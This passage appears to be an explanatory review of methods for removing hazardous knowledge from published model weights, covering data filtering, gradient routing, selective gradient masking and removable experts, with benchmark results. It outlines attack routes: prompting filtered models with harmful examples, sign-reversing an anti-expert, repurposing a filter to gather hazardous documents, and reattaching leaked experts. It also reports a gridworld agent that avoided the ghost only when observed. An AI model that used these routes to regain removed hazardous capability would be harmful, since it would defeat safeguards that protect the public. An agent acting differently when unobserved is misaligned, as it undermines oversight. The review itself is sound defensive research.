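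### Knowledge and tendencies

These results concern facts. Filtering seems to protect much less against toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out generally harmful text. The filtered versions weren't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing examples of harmful answers could make the filtered versions comply.

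Their explanation is that a tendency doesn't require precise knowledge. A model can become rude or compliant by recombining things it learned from harmless text, but it can learn a particular laboratory fact only from the few documents that state it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier results on medicine and toxicity. For a model that must not insult people, withholding the guide therefore gives up the guide's steering without making the published weights much safer.

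### A filtered model published with a guide

Publishing the guide along with the model's weights gives ordinary users the guide's steering by default. Someone who wants to misuse the model can run it without the guide, but then they have only the filtered model. The extra risk comes from the knowledge of misbehaviour that the guide contains.

The developer has little reason to withhold a refusing guide or an anti-expert for toxicity, because neither would be much use to someone who obtained it.

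An anti-expert for hazardous biology could supply the knowledge that the filter removed. Its holder could reverse its sign so that it steers the filtered model towards hazardous text, or have it write passages to put in the model's prompt, since filtered models can use such passages. It could also produce text for retraining the model, and O'Brien and colleagues consider getting such text the main obstacle for an attacker. How well these methods would work depends on how accurate the anti-expert is, and nobody seems to have tested them.

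Even a classifier of finished text, the least dangerous guide in the earlier ranking, could help with retraining. Someone could use a filter designed to remove hazardous documents to collect them instead. The documents may already be public, so the classifier would mostly save that person time and expert labour. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had filtered out.

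### Gradient routing

A model trained on filtered data loses useful text and can still learn from hazardous documents the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Another approach is to train one model on all the data, confine the hazardous knowledge to certain weights, and delete those weights before release.

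Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the basic technique. In ordinary training, software works backwards from the model's error to compute a gradient for every weight, so each example can change all of them. Gradient routing blocks part of this path for chosen examples. If a is an activation and m is a mask that is either 0 or 1, the network replaces a with

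a′ = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect the model's prediction. But where m is 0, the example can't change any weights through that activation.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to make a 28-million-parameter model forget stories about forests. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model so that words from forest stories mainly changed those neurons. Then they deleted the extra neurons and trained briefly on other stories to repair the damage. They call the procedure Expand, Route, Ablate.

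Ordinary filtering resisted retraining better than gradient routing when every forest story was labelled, but gradient routing removed more when only some were. It did so even though the unlabelled stories could change any weight in the model. Cloud and colleagues explain this by what they call absorption. The labelled stories build features for forests in the extra neurons, which stay active on all text and so also help to predict the unlabelled stories. This leaves little error for the remaining weights to correct, so they learn less about forests.

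A comparison with another method supports this explanation. That method gave labelled forest stories a separate module and switched it off for all other text, including unlabelled forest stories. The rest of the model had to learn about forests from the unlabelled stories, so deleting the module removed almost none of the model's knowledge of forests unless every forest story had a label. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations, but words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

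The evidence for dangerous knowledge is weaker. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the model in general. They then repaired the model with a little training on web text and retrained it on two hazardous documents. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on web text. An increase of 0.18 means that the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability on average, a modest effect. The increase was almost as large when the researchers left out the 20 routed words, so the effect wasn't limited to them.

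Gradient routing may also work for conduct, which filtering handles badly. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent on a five-by-five grid to go to a diamond and avoid a ghost. In most episodes, the training software could not observe which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent could detect whether it was being observed. With ordinary rewards, the agent avoided the ghost when observed but went to nearby ghosts when unobserved. The researchers then routed the two behaviours to separate parts of the network and used only the part for reaching the diamond. With 5% of squares under observation, this agent did about as well as the other agents did with 30%. However, an agent on a grid is very different from a chat model, and the method works only if the remaining part of the network behaves sensibly by itself.

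### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a refined version, selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In their largest model, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the part of the layer that follows attention. The software then treats three kinds of training text differently:

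| Training text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | all | only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled as something else | all except the reserved ones | only the others |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

For text on the unwanted subject, a backward mask sets the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero. For text that is clearly about something else, a forward mask sets the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

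The earlier method masked activations, which also disturbed the gradients of other weights further back in the network. The new method computes all the gradients normally and then discards selected ones. This does less damage to general ability and keeps more of the unwanted subject out of the other weights.

To see what happens to mislabelled text, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They defined leakage by comparison with an ordinary model:

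leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, which is encouraging, but the models tested had only 8 million to 64 million parameters.

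A second experiment had more realistic label errors. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The labels applied to whole articles, so some biology remained in articles about medicine or chemistry. They compared their method with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less training computation an ordinary model would need to match each result.

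| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology while keeping more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did, but it slightly reduced general knowledge. The filtered models gained general knowledge because their training budget was the same and more of it went to the remaining subjects.

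Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 13 million tokens of biology for a model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text. It took 85 million for the model trained with the biology filter, and 92 million each for the models trained with the strict filter and with selective gradient masking. In this test, selective gradient masking was about seven times as durable as RMU, but no more durable than strict filtering.

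Part of that durability might have come from the model being slightly worse overall. The researchers checked this by starting from less-trained filtered models with the same general loss. Selective gradient masking still lasted about as long as the biology filter. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

The models were too small to answer hazardous-biology questions meaningfully, so all these results are based on prediction loss. Shilov and colleagues also expect that their models, like models trained on filtered data, could use hazardous material supplied in the prompt.

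*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject and trains it mainly on text about that subject. The developer can include any combination of modules in a copy of the model. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results closely matched those of separate models trained on filtered data, and using several modules together didn't reduce performance.

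### Removable experts

These methods have to start at the beginning of pretraining, so a developer with a finished model can't use them. Jin and colleagues' method, REX (October 2026), works on finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In the largest models they used, each layer has 256 experts and the router picks eight for each token.

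REX has three main steps:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals by multiplying their weights by a number between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and general text only the original ones, and the router can't pick the new experts for general text. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
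3. Delete the new experts, and use RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

In four of the six experiments, the new experts' weights stayed fixed during the second step. In those four, training copied the knowledge and let the originals lose it, rather than moving it.

The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning was ordinary instruction tuning on 250 million tokens with the life-science material removed.

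| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

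Jin and colleagues emphasise the fifth row. If the developer fine-tunes the model before deleting the new experts, the router sends related text to those experts, and deleting them removes whatever they learned. This is the right comparison for a developer that wants to release a finished chat model, and REX clearly beats RMU on it.

The fourth row is closer to the situation of someone who has downloaded the model. The new experts are gone, so further training can change only the remaining weights. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no text on the subject, raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 63.0%. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the score after fine-tuning is almost exactly the score after deletion without RMU. Plausibly, the fine-tuning undid the RMU step and left the effect of the deletion intact. Gemma 4 fits this pattern less well, since its score stayed well below its score after deletion without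 RMU.

REX was more durable in cybersecurity, where the same fine-tuning raised the stripped Qwen3.5's score from 28.2% to 35.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. Even in biology, the deletion had some lasting effect. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't regain any hazardous knowledge after harmless fine-tuning, and they also withstood long retraining on the hazardous subject itself. The models and tests differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but filtering before pretraining looks more reliable so far.

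General ability fell somewhat. Jin and colleagues report that deleting the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than 3 points. The stripped model scored 5.2 points below the original model (77.2% versus 82.4%). Across the three models, more than half of the loss in the biology experiments came from questions on biology and health.

### Keeping the full version as a guide

Training a model with removable parts produces a full version and a public version. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the full version to vetted users, such as medical researchers, and Jin and colleagues also have authorised users in mind. None of these projects used the full version as a private guide for the public one. Cloud and colleagues come closest, suggesting that strong activity in the reserved part of a model could show when the model is using a restricted ability.

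A private guide of this kind seems possible on a hosted service. The two versions already share a vocabulary. With REX they also share all their weights except the new experts, so the provider could keep one copy of the model in memory and run it with and without those experts. It would still have to do the computation for both versions.

The simplest design would treat the full version as an anti-expert and subtract its scores from the public version's:

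z_new = z_public + α(z_public − z_full)

The public and full versions nearly agree on ordinary text, so the subtraction would change little there. But suppose three words could come next in a hazardous procedure. The public version gives them nearly equal probabilities of 30%, 35% and 35%, while the full version gives the first, which is correct, 90% and the others 5% each. With α = 1, the subtraction lowers the correct word's probability from 30% to 2%.

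This design would fail when a user pastes the procedure into the prompt, which is where a filtered or stripped model most needs help, because both versions can read the answer there. If the public version gives the correct word a probability of 90% and the full version gives it 92%, subtracting the difference lowers the probability only to about 88%. The provider would do better to train the full version as a discriminator, which could use its knowledge of the subject to recognise that the pasted material is hazardous.

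This requires the full version to be good at the subject, which isn't guaranteed. With Shilov and colleagues' standard settings, an ordinary model could match the full version's biology with 85% less computation, so the full version had not learned the subject well. Looser masks reduced this figure to 30%, but the public version then kept more biology. An ordinary model could match the public version's biology with 88% less computation, compared with 99% less under the standard settings.

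The private guide would steer only the hosted service, since people who run the published weights themselves never send the guide their text. Keeping the full version also creates a risk of theft. When Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the stripped Qwen3.5, its WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% without further training. If those experts leaked, anyone with a compatible public copy could do the same, and the developer couldn't withdraw the copies. A developer that doesn't need the full version can avoid this risk by destroying the experts after the last round of training.
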